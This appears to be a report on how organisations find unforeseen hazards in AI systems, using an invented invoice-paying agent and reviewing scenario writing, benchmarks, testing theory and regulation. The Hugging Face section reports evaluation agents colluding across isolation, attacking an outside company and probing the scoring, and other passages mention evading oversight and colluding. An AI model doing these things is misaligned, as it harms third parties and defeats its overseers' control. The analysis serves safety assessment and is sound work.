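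The researchers also recorded how the harms came about, linking 198 incidents to malicious use but only six to a plausible use that the developer had failed to anticipate. This fits the earlier point that new uses often cause familiar harms. However, outsiders working from news reports can rarely know what a developer anticipated.

Li and colleagues expect their incidents, like those in other databases, to be skewed towards what the public readily recognises, such as a faked video of a politician. Companies have little reason to report problems they find during testing, and employees who secretly use AI at work have good reason to keep quiet. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so gradual harms seldom appear. One incident involves job loss and two involve environmental harm. If the invoice agent's mistakes slowly drove small suppliers away, probably no database would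 record it.

All these observations can be made only after something has happened. That may be acceptable for a late payment or a flood of bad stories, but it is a poor way to learn about an irreversible harm.

### Writing the story before estimating its odds

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have not happened, and that a separate group estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They take the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme. Its organisers once described a car bomb with radioactive material at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the date, hour and wind direction, and asked insurers what they would have to pay.

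Each event in such a scenario has an actor (a person, a machine or nature) and an action that leads to the next event. The writers add whatever context the estimators will need. The scenario should include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the harm, so that readers can see where to intervene.

A scenario for the invoice company could begin with the holidays that its assessors left out of their work on autonomy:

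1. In August, everyone who can release large payments is away.
2. A supplier delivers a broken machine and sends a bill for 12,000 euros.
3. The agent prepares the payment, and nobody releases it.
4. The supplier sends a reminder and offers to replace the bill with three bills of 4,000 euros.
5. The agent accepts, and pays all three on its own because each is under 5,000 euros.
6. The supplier goes bankrupt before the company can get its money back.

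The hazard is that anyone can get around the limit by splitting a bill. The fifth event is the best place to intervene, since the company could apply the limit to each supplier's monthly total. The story includes no fraud or misread number, and a test that used one invoice at a time would never produce this sequence of events.

The writers pass the story to people who had no part in it, perhaps an accountant and the bank's fraud team, who estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues want outsiders to do this because people who have just written a vivid story may find it too convincing. The estimators can decide that a frightening scenario is very unlikely. The organisation that produced the story then collects the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts on another.

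The paper includes a formula for what a company overlooks if it does not write scenarios. Let λ be the estimated number of such events a year, ξ the average loss from one, and π the share of this risk that people would have noticed anyway. The company underestimates its expected yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the estimators estimate that the split bill happens 0.05 times a year and loses 12,000 euros each time, and the staff would have noticed a fifth of the risk anyway. The company then underestimates its losses by 0.8 × 0.05 × 12,000 = 480 euros a year.

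The formula measures the gap between two estimates, not how far either is from the truth. Carpenter and colleagues' basic model assumes that random errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but real estimators might all err in the same direction, with no past events to correct them. The insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate only the losses. Estimating how often something unprecedented will happen is harder, and a small change in that number can reorder a whole list of scenarios.

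The stories can also be lopsided, because writers are likely to produce variations on things they have read about, dramatic events, and problems in their own field. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using varied teams and reviewing how they choose their subjects, and accept that some events will remain beyond anyone's imagination. They still think biased speculation is better than none, as long as it adds new scenarios. That seems right for identifying hazards, but less clearly right for deciding where to spend money, because a company with 50 stories about fraud and none about wages may conclude that fraud is its main problem.

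Unlike a flood or a reactor, an AI system with harmful aims might learn which scenarios people have prepared for and choose something else. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret. This would also keep them from criminals, but it would prevent other companies from learning from them. The method is still a proposal, although scenario exercises are common in the armed forces and in insurance. Nobody has yet compared the scenarios it produces with later AI incidents.

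### The Hugging Face incident as a test

An incident from July 2026 allows a rough comparison of this kind. While OpenAI was evaluating the cyber skills of many AI agents, some of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

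METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

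This was mostly a competence-based hazard. The agents were good at what the evaluation measured, and they used that skill on a company unrelated to the evaluation. The evaluation was also meant to be a safety measure. Assessors who see testing as a way to discover hazards may overlook the hazards it can create.

Published work had named the hazards involved, but only under broad headings. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a misaligned model might get around its developer's internal security measures. OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covered dangerous cyber skills and listed the undermining of safeguards as a subject for research. Slattery and colleagues have a subdomain for multi-agent risks, although few of the documents they compared mention any. To check a system for "multi-agent risks", a tester would have needed a more specific question, such as whether agents in an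 evaluation could contact one another and reach outside computers.

The characteristics that Wisakanto and colleagues list could have led to more specific questions:

| Characteristic | Question about the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | What might the agents do if nobody approves each step? |
| Software and AI engineering | Could they break into a system that is not part of the test? |
| Access control | What can they reach, including one another? |
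| Speed and scale | What changes if more than a thousand run at once? |

The list of characteristics would therefore have pointed the assessors towards the hazard only if they had treated the evaluation as part of the system's setting. If they had described the product that customers would later use, they could have answered all 104 questions without considering the evaluation. The assessors would also have needed to think of a reason for the agents to attack an outsider, and an interest in the scoring is much harder to think of beforehand than to accept in hindsight.

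Hindsight makes the table look better than it should. Its four rows come from a list of 61 characteristics, and anyone who knows what happened can pick the ones that fit. The same four would fit hundreds of other incidents that have not happened. A fairer test would use people who had not heard of the incident, or a language model trained only on text from before July 2026. They would read a description of the evaluation taken from documents of that time and list the hazards they saw. Researchers could then count how often an attack on an outside company appeared, and how far down the list.

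The open-ended searches would probably have had mixed results. A grid of risky requests would have been little help, because it tests one answer at a time and the incident depended on many agents acting together over several days. An audit of a single agent might have revealed an unusual interest in how tests are scored, but not what hundreds of agents would do about it. Scenario-writers could have imagined the attack, but their estimators might well have ranked it near the bottom. Observation did reveal the hazard, but only after Hugging Face had been harmed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

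The Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the first in April. If somebody had noticed those breaches at the time and told other developers, OpenAI could have listed the hazard before its own evaluation began.

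## Dividing effort between structured and open-ended search

Once someone has reported an attack like the one on Hugging Face, assessors can ask about such attacks before every evaluation. Until then, finding the hazard takes an open-ended search and some luck. Assessment hours are limited, so someone has to decide how to divide them between structured and open-ended search.

Structured search leaves a record that an auditor can check, and a colleague can ask the same questions next year, though the answers may differ, as they did between the two workshops at the London clinic. Most findings will be variants of known hazards, because the categories come from what people already know. There are exceptions, such as the text filter that removes newly coined words, which Rismani and colleagues found with structured methods and had not seen discussed elsewhere.

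An hour of open-ended search may reveal a hazard that no category suggested, or nothing at all. The searchers can record who took part and what they tried, but they can't say what share of the hazard space they examined. An auditor who reads "two testers used the agent for a week and noticed nothing odd" learns little about what hazards remain.

### Filling gaps and extending lines

Structured search can find some hazards beyond the known knowns. Wisakanto and colleagues use interpolation to find unknown knowns and extrapolation to find known unknowns.

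For the invoice agent, interpolation might start from the fact that the agent handles ordinary invoices well and credit notes badly. If the assessor asks the clerk what falls between the two, the clerk may mention provisional invoices. Extrapolation might start from the payment limit. The agent makes small mistakes with bills under 5,000 euros, so the assessor asks what the same mistakes would cost if the limit were higher.

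Searching between known findings and extending an existing line of inquiry both require a starting point, so they miss hazards that depend on a property nobody has listed. For these unknown unknowns, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest methods closer to open-ended search.

### Breadth against depth

Assessors also have to choose between examining a few threats closely and many briefly. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to "an excellent answer to the wrong question".

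A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the company has 20 hours for 20 characteristics. Each characteristic has one serious hazard, and assessors have a 30% chance of finding it in each hour they spend on that characteristic. If they spend one hour on each characteristic, they find 20 × 0.3 = 6 hazards on average. If they spend four hours on each of five characteristics, they find only 5 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 3.8 on average, because they may spend the later hours on a characteristic whose hazard they have already found.

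The calculation assumes that the first hour is as productive as the second. If every hazard takes at least three hours to find, the broad search will find none, but the deep search may still find several. The poisoned notes could be one such hazard, since a false account number may stay in the file for weeks before it affects a payment. A sensible compromise is to examine every characteristic briefly, then return to those where a slow or hidden hazard would do the most damage.

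### Anchoring on given categories

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to whatever they saw first. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that predefined categories and examples may anchor assessors and keep them from considering unconventional risks. Their own workbook could do this, because it supplies example scenarios at each level of severity to help assessors think, some in which the system succeeds at something harmful and some in which it fails. An assessor who has just read an example about deceptive emails may well come up with more hazards involving deceptive emails rather than other kinds.

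Categories can also make people discard an idea they already had. For example, one group at the London clinic largely dropped its idea about patients' understanding of their treatment.

Assessors can reduce anchoring by listing hazards before they see the 61 characteristics, since they can't forget the categories once they have read them. Each person should write their list alone, because the first person to speak in a meeting can anchor the others. Wisakanto and colleagues already use this precaution for estimates. Their team members judge likelihood and severity independently, and compare their reasons only when the results differ widely.

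The drawback is that people working without prompts will spend some of their time on obvious hazards. Five of them may all write down the forged invoice. This duplication is still partly useful, because a capture-recapture estimate needs overlap between independent lists.

### How benchmark makers divide their effort

Published tests give some indication of where AI safety researchers are looking. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems. They sorted the benchmarks into the four cells of awareness and understanding:

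| Cell | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | ToxiGen measures a well-documented kind of toxic text |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | GPTFuzz searches for new ways around a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | CARNOVEL treats poor performance on unfamiliar data as a safety problem |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | LLMArena shows what happens when several models interact |

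The team searched a preprint server and the papers from the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences for safety-related words together with "benchmark". They then read and coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, new batches revealed no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to make sure.

Two team members separately coded ten benchmarks and discussed every disagreement, and the whole team revised the rules. The team then divided the benchmarks among themselves, and a second person checked the coding of each benchmark. A checker who sees the first person's answer may be anchored by it, so this is weaker than having two people code everything independently. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative.

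The imbalance is too large for a few classification errors to explain. Even if the team wrongly placed 20 benchmarks among the known knowns, correcting the errors would leave 150 of the 210 in that cell. But the figures count published benchmarks, which are a poor measure of total effort. A benchmark that took a week to write counts as much as one that took a year. The search also missed open-ended work that nobody presents as a benchmark, which probably includes most audits, monitoring and scenario-writing. The share of effort that goes to unknown unknowns could therefore be well above 1%.

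Benchmarks also probably cannot test for unknown unknowns. To score an answer, a benchmark's makers need some idea of what a bad answer looks like, so they must already be aware of the hazard. According to the review, 186 of the 210 benchmarks use data fixed in advance, which makes them unlikely to reveal hazards their makers did not anticipate.

The two benchmarks in the last cell are included because creating them led to discoveries. Perez and colleagues had language models write the tests for one, and Yu and colleagues credit this work with revealing unexpected behaviour, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The other, LLMArena, revealed herding, in which interacting models start to copy one another. Building a benchmark can therefore uncover an unknown unknown, but running the finished benchmark again mostly measures a hazard that is already known.

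Yu and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks should try to capture undiscovered failures, because these can do real harm. They recommend varying test inputs automatically, running experiments with several interacting models, and letting outsiders submit findings. All three would put more effort into making new tests. That seems right, although a constantly changing benchmark makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's.

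### Random tests and tests by category

Software researchers have studied a narrower version of this choice since the 1980s. In partition testing, testers divide a program's possible inputs into categories and try at least one from each. In random testing, they draw inputs at random from the whole space.

Partition testing turned out to have only a small advantage over random testing, though it sounds obviously better. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) recount that Duran and Ntafos found about as many errors with random testing as with partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments under different conditions, and partition testing was slightly better each time.

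For example, suppose half of the company's invoices are scans of paper and half are electronic files. The agent misreads 2% of the scans and none of the files, but the testers don't know this. They have time for 100 tests.

| How the testers choose | Tests of scans | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all invoices | About 50 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4% |
| Half from each category | 50 | 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6% |
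| Mostly electronic files | 10 | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3% |
| Mostly scans | 90 | 1 − 0.98⁹⁰ = 83.8% |

Dividing the tests evenly is barely better than drawing them at random. Dividing them unevenly can be much better or much worse, depending on whether the testers favour the right category. If they pick the favoured category by tossing a coin, their average chance is (18.3% + 83.8%) / 2 = 51%, which is worse than drawing the tests at random.

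A split of 90 to 10 beats an even one only if the testers are at least 69% sure that the scans are the problem. If they are 60% sure, the best split is 60 to 40, which raises their chance of success from 63.6% to 64.3%. A vague suspicion therefore justifies only a small shift in effort. Weyuker and Jeng concluded more generally that the value of partition testing depends on how the failure rate varies between categories.

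### Why proportional allocation is safe

T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu (not the Yu of the benchmark review) proved in the 1990s that dividing tests among categories never does worse on average than random testing if each category's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs.

Tests divided among categories in proportion to their shares of the inputs are never more likely to miss every failure than the same number of random tests. Suppose category i contains a share pᵢ of the inputs and has a failure rate θᵢ. With n proportional tests, the chance of seeing no failure is the product of (1 − θᵢ)^(n × pᵢ) over all categories. With n random tests, it is (1 − the average failure rate)ⁿ. The first is the weighted geometric mean of the categories' success rates, raised to the power n, and the second is their weighted arithmetic mean, raised to the same power. A geometric mean is never larger than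 the corresponding arithmetic mean.

For the scans and files, the arithmetic mean of 0.98 and 1 is 0.99, and the geometric mean is 0.98995. The two are so close that the testers gain almost nothing by testing in proportion. They gain much more when the failures are concentrated. Suppose 1% of the invoices are credit notes, and the agent mishandles every one of them but nothing else. The overall failure rate is still 1%, so 100 random tests have a 63.4% chance of revealing the problem. If the 100 tests are divided in proportion, they include exactly one credit note and are certain to reveal the problem.

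Weyuker and Jeng also considered this case ideal, because every input in a category fails or none does. Categories are therefore worth choosing carefully. But testers can seldom allocate tests in exact proportion to category size when categories are small. With 100 tests, a type of document that makes up 0.1% of invoices should receive a tenth of a test, and a tester who rounds this down to zero will not find any problem with that type.

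### What a systematic test may cost

So far every test has taken the same amount of time. In practice, drawing an invoice from the archive takes seconds, while writing a test for a particular category takes longer because somebody has to analyse the system first. Böhme and Paul worked out how much longer a systematic test can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

Inputs can be divided into groups so that all the inputs in a group either reveal the same error or reveal none. An ideal systematic tester tries exactly one input from each group, while a random tester often tries the same group more than once. Both aim for a chosen degree of confidence, x, which they reach when the groups they have tested contain a share x of all inputs.

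Systematic testing progresses steadily, while random testing starts fast and slows down as more of its tests land in groups already reached. If there are 100 equal-sized groups and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one, random testing covers 55% of the inputs in the time systematic testing covers 40%, and both reach 80% at the same time.

Böhme and Paul derive a limit on the cost of a systematic test, as a multiple of the cost of a random one:

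maximum cost = 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

Here e is about 2.718. For 90% confidence, the limit is 1 / (2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. The limit is approximate and meant to hold for any program, whatever the sizes of the groups. When many groups are equally large, the two methods are equally efficient at a lower value. The table gives the limit and this lower value in minutes, for a company that needs 10 minutes to draw an invoice at random and check how the agent handled it.

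| Confidence wanted | Equal groups | Limit for any program |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 90% | 26 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 47 minutes | About 6 hours |

Systematic tests are worth more effort when the company wants to leave less out. The limits in the right-hand column are generous, however. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, systematic tests often had to take considerably less time than the limit to reach a given confidence sooner. When the aim was to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, they could take much longer if a few groups were huge and a great many were tiny. Hazards may well be distributed like that, with a few turning up constantly and many almost never.

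Böhme and Paul also propose mixing the two methods. A tester starts with random tests and tracks how long each new discovery takes. When the next one is likely to take longer than a systematic test would, the tester switches. If systematic tests take twice as long as random ones and all groups are equally large, the tester switches after random tests have reached half of the groups. If they take five times as long, the tester switches after 80%. In the simulations, the mixture did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both.

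### Where the comparison breaks down

Both methods in the theory are closer to structured search than to open-ended search. Random testing resembles open-ended search in that nobody chooses a category before each test, but it needs a defined space to draw from, and open-ended search is meant to find hazards outside any space the assessors have defined. For example, a sample of invoices from January to March contains none from December, however many tests are run. The theory therefore cannot be used to decide how many hours to spend on open-ended search.

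The ideal systematic tester does not exist either. Böhme and Paul assume that the same input always gives the same result and that one input represents its whole group. But an AI agent may refuse a forged invoice 99 times and pay it the hundredth time, and a category such as "memory" contains both harmless and dangerous cases. Stefani and colleagues cite an older model of software testing, by Voas, which adds that a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty part, that part does something wrong, and the error shows up in a result that somebody sees. A test of the poisoned notes fails the last condition if the testers look only at that day's payments.

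Another difference is that the theory ignores severity. It counts every error once, whether the agent omits a reference number or empties the bank account. Benchmarks often have the same limitation. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Severity can greatly change the best division of tests. Suppose the testers think scans and electronic files are equally likely to have the 2% failure rate, but a failure with scans would cost three times as much. To minimize the expected loss from an undetected failure, they should test 77 scans and 23 files. If a scan failure would cost eight times as much, they should test only scans. But few testers know relative costs so precisely, and they can't correct a mistaken estimate about a category they never test. A company that weights its tests by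 severity should therefore keep at least a few for every category.

How often people encounter a hazard matters too. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 81% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. The two look similar. But in a collection of real conversations, sexual content was over seven times as common. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives 1.15% of conversations for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism. (A table in the main text swaps the two results, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

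Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that uniform coverage can misdirect testing effort, and they point to the alternative of sampling inputs as often as they occur in use. That would help find the invoice company's everyday errors, but it would rarely test the December invoices, which might be 2 documents among 10,000 in a year. Their own method divides critical parameters into finer bins, so those parameters get more tests even if the dangerous values are rare.

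### A workable division

The theory still supports parts of a plan: starting with quick and varied tests, respecting the size of each category unless there is good evidence against it, and putting more time into a systematic test when an omission would do serious harm. The rest of the plan comes from the arguments about anchoring and undefined spaces. The invented example below shows how 100 hours of work on the invoice agent might be divided. No formula gives the exact hours.

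| Hours | Work | Kind of search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each participant lists hazards alone, before seeing any categories | Open-ended |
| 30 | The assessors answer all 104 questions about the characteristics, at about 17 minutes each | Structured |
| 35 | They return to the characteristics where the harm could be most severe | Structured |
| 20 | Testers use the agent freely, look through old payments and write scenarios | Open-ended |
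| 5 | The assessors turn unexpected findings into new categories | Both |

The assessors spend the first 40 hours searching broadly. Much of what they find will be familiar, but they will learn roughly where severe harm is possible, and they need to know this before they can weight anything by severity. For this agent, they would probably spend most of the next 35 hours on autonomy, the payment tool and the notes. They would add no time to the 17 minutes a question already spent on the agent's effect on ecosystems.

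The company should set aside the 20 hours for later open-ended search in advance. Structured search always has a next item, and each completed item looks like progress. Two open-ended testers who have found nothing by Wednesday look idle, so a manager with a deadline will be tempted to move them to the list of questions. But a few days without a finding are weak evidence that the next day will produce none.

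Reserving this time leaves less for the characteristics. With 20 more hours on them, the assessors might have found another hazard like the unpaid wages, and the testers may find nothing. A smaller reserve would be reasonable for a narrow product with a long record of incidents. A larger one is easier to justify for a general-purpose model that has just gained a new ability, because the developer's existing categories describe the model as it was before the change.

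The hours reserved for open-ended search are most useful in areas the structured search did not cover. The assessors' records are a good place to start because they list situations nobody considered, such as the weeks when all the finance staff are on holiday. The company could also bring in people who took no part in the earlier work and give the testers documents from outside the original sample.

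Assessors can use what they find in an open-ended search to improve the structured one. The company can fix the December problem with a single check, but the problem also suggests a broader category, "documents that replace earlier documents". Working through that category, the assessors might ask about amended orders, a second reminder with a different total, or a supplier that cancels an invoice by telephone. They would be less likely to think of these cases if the category were as narrow as "provisional invoices in December" or as vague as "timing".

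Existing categories may also need dividing. Yu and colleagues describe research in which requests under the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. A test set drawn mostly from one group could provide little information about the other, although both would count as coverage of the same label.

Results from open-ended search can also inform later estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team that gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. Assessors can use that figure as partial evidence of how likely one step in a scenario is, after checking how closely the test conditions resemble real use.

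New categories make every later assessment longer. A 62nd characteristic would add two questions to the existing 104 and 61 pairs to the 1,830 that assessors could examine. The company should therefore try a new category once on the current system before adding it to the permanent list. If "documents that replace earlier documents" leads only to the December invoices, it can remain a single entry in the register.

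## When to stop, and how to act on an incomplete list

The invoice company's assessors will use up their planned 100 hours whether or not they have found the most serious hazards. Assessors can also end a search for other reasons, and what they can infer about the remaining hazards depends on why they stopped.

| Reason for stopping | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assessors have visited every category | They skipped no question on their list | The list may lack a category, and some answers may be poor |
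| New types of hazard have become rare | The same people will probably find little more by the same method | Other people or methods might find plenty |
| The estimate of missed hazards is low | Few hazards remain within reach of the sample or the teams | The estimate ignores anything outside the sample and may miss hazards that are hard to find |
| The deadline has arrived | Nothing about the hazards | Everything |

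The company can check with little effort whether the assessors are finding fewer hazards because they have run out of ideas. Suppose they found nine hazards in their first ten hours, four in the next ten and one in the last ten. Before they stop, they could invite a supplier's bookkeeper for an afternoon. If she names five new hazards, the assessors had run out of ideas while there were still hazards to find.

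The value of more searching also depends on what a missed hazard could cost. If a day of searching costs 400 euros and one day in ten reveals a hazard that would have cost 3,000 euros, a day saves 300 euros on average, and stopping is reasonable. If the agent could pay bills of any size and the average hazard would cost 20,000 euros, a day would save 2,000 euros on average, and continuing is worthwhile. Both figures are guesses about hazards nobody has found, but a company can still justify a shorter search by limiting what its agent can do.

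The company could decide in advance to stop searching when the assessors have answered all 104 questions and two days of testing by newcomers have produced only variants of known hazards. If the launch date comes first, the agent could start work with permission only to prepare payments, and a person would release each one until the search is finished.

### The European Code of Practice

Regulators also have to set rules without a complete list. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, which are specific to the capabilities of such models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

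Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

They must also look for others, in four steps:

1. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For this they use general research, information about their own and similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office.
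2. They analyse the nature of each risk, such as how fast it could develop and whether anyone could reverse the harm, and its possible sources.
3. They decide which of these risks are systemic.
4. They write scenarios for each systemic risk, including the four named ones.

The second step draws on three lists of possible sources, which the table condenses from the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

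| Kind of source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Cyberattack; weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones; serious infringement of rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-term planning; reasoning about itself; evading oversight; copying, improving or modifying itself; automating AI research; handling several media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
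| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; disregard for the law; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; method of release; level of human oversight; removable safeguards; exposure to theft of the model; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attack and defence; vulnerability of the surroundings; lack of transparency; interaction with other AI systems; unsuitable use |

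The Code describes these 37 entries as a non-exhaustive starting point. They resemble the characteristics that Wisakanto and colleagues use, with a separate list for what a model tends to do. That list included "colluding" with other AI systems a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although only as a broad heading.

The third step could discard a hazard too soon. A double payment in December at one company is not a systemic risk, but it might be if agents built on the same model made that mistake at 100,000 companies. A developer who sees only one report has little reason to keep the hazard on the list. This matters less for the four named risks, which stay on the list whatever the developer thinks of them.

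The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. But this testing is part of analysing risks the developer has already identified, so a developer could comply by exploring freely within cyberattack and manipulation and nowhere else. Monitoring after release partly makes up for this, because its results feed into the next round of risk identification.

The named risks will need revision as models change. The experts who led drafting of the chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a foresight unit because, in their experience, nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office.

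The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were to begin a year later. As of October 2026, regulators have therefore had about two months to show how strictly they will judge a developer's search for unlisted risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the Code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough developers adopt it.

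### Unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, a car industry standard for driver assistance and automated driving, deals with unknown hazards more directly. It covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes how such harm can start when lens flare distorts a camera image or a manhole cover produces a false radar reflection.

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the invoice agent, the same division might look like this:

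| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A forged invoice | A regular supplier's ordinary bill |
| **Unknown** | A provisional invoice and its correction, before the interview with the clerk | An unusual layout that nobody has tried and the agent reads correctly |

Developers reduce the set of known hazardous scenarios by changing the system, and the set of unknown ones by searching for new scenarios. The interview made the December invoices a known hazardous scenario, and a check for earlier provisional invoices would make it harmless. Before release, developers have to argue that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough, but they don't have to show that none exist.

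Such an argument usually needs a lot of driving or simulation. By the rule of three, a developer who wants 95% confidence that harmful events occur less than once per million kilometres needs 3 million kilometres without one. The test roads must resemble those that customers use, and a major software update may restart the count.

Rueß and Burton explain why even a long test may not be enough. An automated car works in an "open context", which nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Some conditions are unknown beforehand, and new ones appear as the surroundings change. Developers may also choose the wrong criteria for "safe enough", because these depend on the same incomplete specification. Rueß and Burton suggest that engineers aim to be as certain as reasonably possible, by analogy with the established principle of making risks as low as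 reasonably practicable.

The invoice company has one advantage over a car maker because its staff can look at a payment before it goes out, whereas an emergency brake has to act faster than any person could intervene.

### Company frameworks and their tracked risks

Leading AI developers publish their own safety frameworks, which mostly use capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which the developer must add particular safeguards, such as a given level of ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds use ability as a substitute for risk. Older industries define their limits by harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

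A threshold also needs a named capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Nobody can measure an unnamed hazard, so it cannot meet these criteria. The framework also has research categories for risks that do not yet meet these criteria. They are a sensible place to keep a hazard that someone has noticed but cannot measure, though they do not help anyone notice one.

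Ziosi and colleagues list open problems and deliberately offer no solutions. One is how to identify unprecedented events when the available records describe only the past. Another is how to find risks that come from complex interactions, which existing techniques capture poorly. They also cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that a risk taxonomy based on little data can seem complete when it isn't.

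Many developers compare a new model with an earlier one, or with a competitor's, to judge how much risk it adds. Because this baseline moves, small increases accumulate. If each version may be 5% riskier than the last, the tenth update can leave the risk 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 times as high as at the start, even though each comparison looked acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues add that competition between developers can make this worse. For the invoice agent, the company could avoid the problem by comparing every version with the clerk's record from before the agent arrived.

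### A safety case built on continuing discovery

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In older industries, engineers typically base it on an analysis of all the hazards they have identified before the system starts operating. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a full list of hazards is infeasible for AI, because developers discover some capabilities and risks only when they test a system under realistic conditions. It proposes a "discovery-driven" pattern, in which the continuing search for hazards becomes part of the evidence.

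The main claim is limited to a stated setting and stated controls. An invented version for the invoice agent might be: "The agent is safe for paying domestic suppliers while the bank enforces its limits." Four parts support it:

1. Controls: the bank blocks payments above 20,000 euros a week, and the company has tested the block.
2. Explanation and repair: the agent paid twice in December because the correction had a new number, so it now looks for an earlier provisional invoice.
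3. Remaining risk: the agent made no double payment in 300 varied tests after the repair, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate in such cases is below 1%.
4. Continuing discovery: the company records each new type of problem, and certain findings lead to a new assessment.

The parts rely on different kinds of reasoning. The first is a deduction that holds as long as the bank's block works. The second infers a cause from its effects, and Lee and colleagues warn that this depends on expert judgement and can be skewed by confirmation bias. The third generalises from a sample, so it cannot guarantee future behaviour.

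Using this pattern is more honest than claiming to have found every hazard. It also gives the company a reason to keep looking after the launch, since the argument weakens as the evidence gets old. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that replaces one of two reviewers of government tenders. That example doesn't test the discovery-driven pattern, because it uses another of their patterns, which compares a system with an accepted alternative.

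### What would count against the argument

An argument from continuing discovery can be made to fit almost any result. If the testers find ten new hazards, the company can say that its search works. If they find none, it can say that the agent is safe. To make the argument mean something, the company has to decide beforehand which results would defeat it. Reasonable ones might be:

| Result | Why it counts against the argument |
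|---|---|
| Equal amounts of testing keep revealing as many new types as before | Many hazards probably remain |
| Suppliers and the bank report most of the new hazards | The company learns from harm more than from its own search |
| Testers miss six of ten faults that a colleague planted | The search overlooks even faults that somebody could think of |
| A double payment occurs again after the repair | The company misunderstood the cause |
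| Money leaves by a route that the bank's limit does not cover | The claim about the controls was wrong |

If the company brings in better testers, they may find more new hazards even if the agent is no worse than before. The company should therefore compare only periods with similar effort and similar testers, and treat a period with different effort or testers as a new search.

The outline by Lee and colleagues applies its numerical threshold to a risk that developers have already found and repaired. It links new discoveries to monitoring triggers but sets no limit on their number or severity. Another of their patterns, for systems that change after release, uses limits that developers declare in advance. Such limits would help here too. For instance, the company could declare that two new hazards in a month with possible losses above 5,000 euros will suspend the agent's permission to pay.

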